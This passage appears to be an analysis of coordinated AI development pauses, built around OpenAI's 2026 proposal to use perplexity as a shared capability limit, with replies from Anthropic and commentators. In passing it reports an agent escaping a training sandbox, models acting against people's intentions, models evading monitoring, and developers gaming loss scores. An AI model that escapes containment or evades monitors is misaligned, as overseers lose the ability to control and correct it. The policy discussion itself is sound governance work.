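A shared pause removes much of the reason to dismiss an alarm, because the company that raises it no longer falls behind. But it also makes false alarms far more disruptive, because one company's error stops all the others. Suppose five companies each have a safe model and use the two-of-three rule with the shared flaw, so each has a 7.7% chance of a false alarm. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company stops all five is about 33%. A shared auditor could reduce that chance by checking an alarm before the other companies had to act. Meanwhile, the company that raised it would take precautions alone.

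OpenAI's pause in August 2026 showed how far companies were from coordinated pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. That may have been true, since the break-in involved OpenAI's models and systems. But under a coordinated scheme, Anthropic would have had to show this to someone else before carrying on.

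### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a common measure that might make coordination easier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for comparing developers' models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Testers show the model a passage it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it gave to each token that came next. For a passage of N tokens:

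loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens

perplexity = e^loss

Loss is the natural log of perplexity. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2 and its loss is 0.69. A better predictor has a lower score on both scales.

On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI also said that in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox,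 it had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost".

A perplexity trigger avoids many of the faults that cause false capability alarms. Perplexity needs no answer key or grader, the model has no tools to look up answers, and developers measure it before the later training that teaches a model to refuse requests. It is also available early. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) notes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

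The measurement can still cause a false alarm if the test passages have leaked into the training data, because the model will then predict them too well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. He doubts, but doesn't rule out, the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that the shape of OpenAI's published trend is an artefact.

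Comparisons between companies are harder because each divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Pachocki, whom Davidmanheim quotes, expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, a range so narrow that splitting the same text into 3% more tokens would move a model from one end to the other. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the problem.

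The larger weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as showing that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score might not have triggered a pause at any point while reasoning models were being developed.

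Kaplan's figures also show that loss can be a poor guide to ability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives them alongside the company's own scores for overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

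A limit on loss alone might also push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, because they couldn't improve pretraining. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely than pretraining to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

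People disagree about how easily companies could cheat. Kaplan argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, makes the same objection and would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that a developer could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset. Perplexity is therefore much harder to distort by accident than on purpose, and an outside auditor would need to see how a company had trained the model as well as its score.

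The proposal is also unfinished. Constantin notes that OpenAI's post gives no first limit, doesn't say who would check compliance, and sets no penalty. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) was harsher in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too dismissive of a company that has published sensitive data about its own progress, but the trigger can't stop anything until it has a numerical limit.

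Kaplan would keep perplexity and add three measures, according to 凤凰网: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Developers would have to decide how to combine the four. If each had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm and any one could stop a run, they would stop a safe model 34% of the time. Requiring at least two alarms would cut that to about 5%, but would let through a model that was exceptionally good at evading monitoring and unremarkable otherwise.
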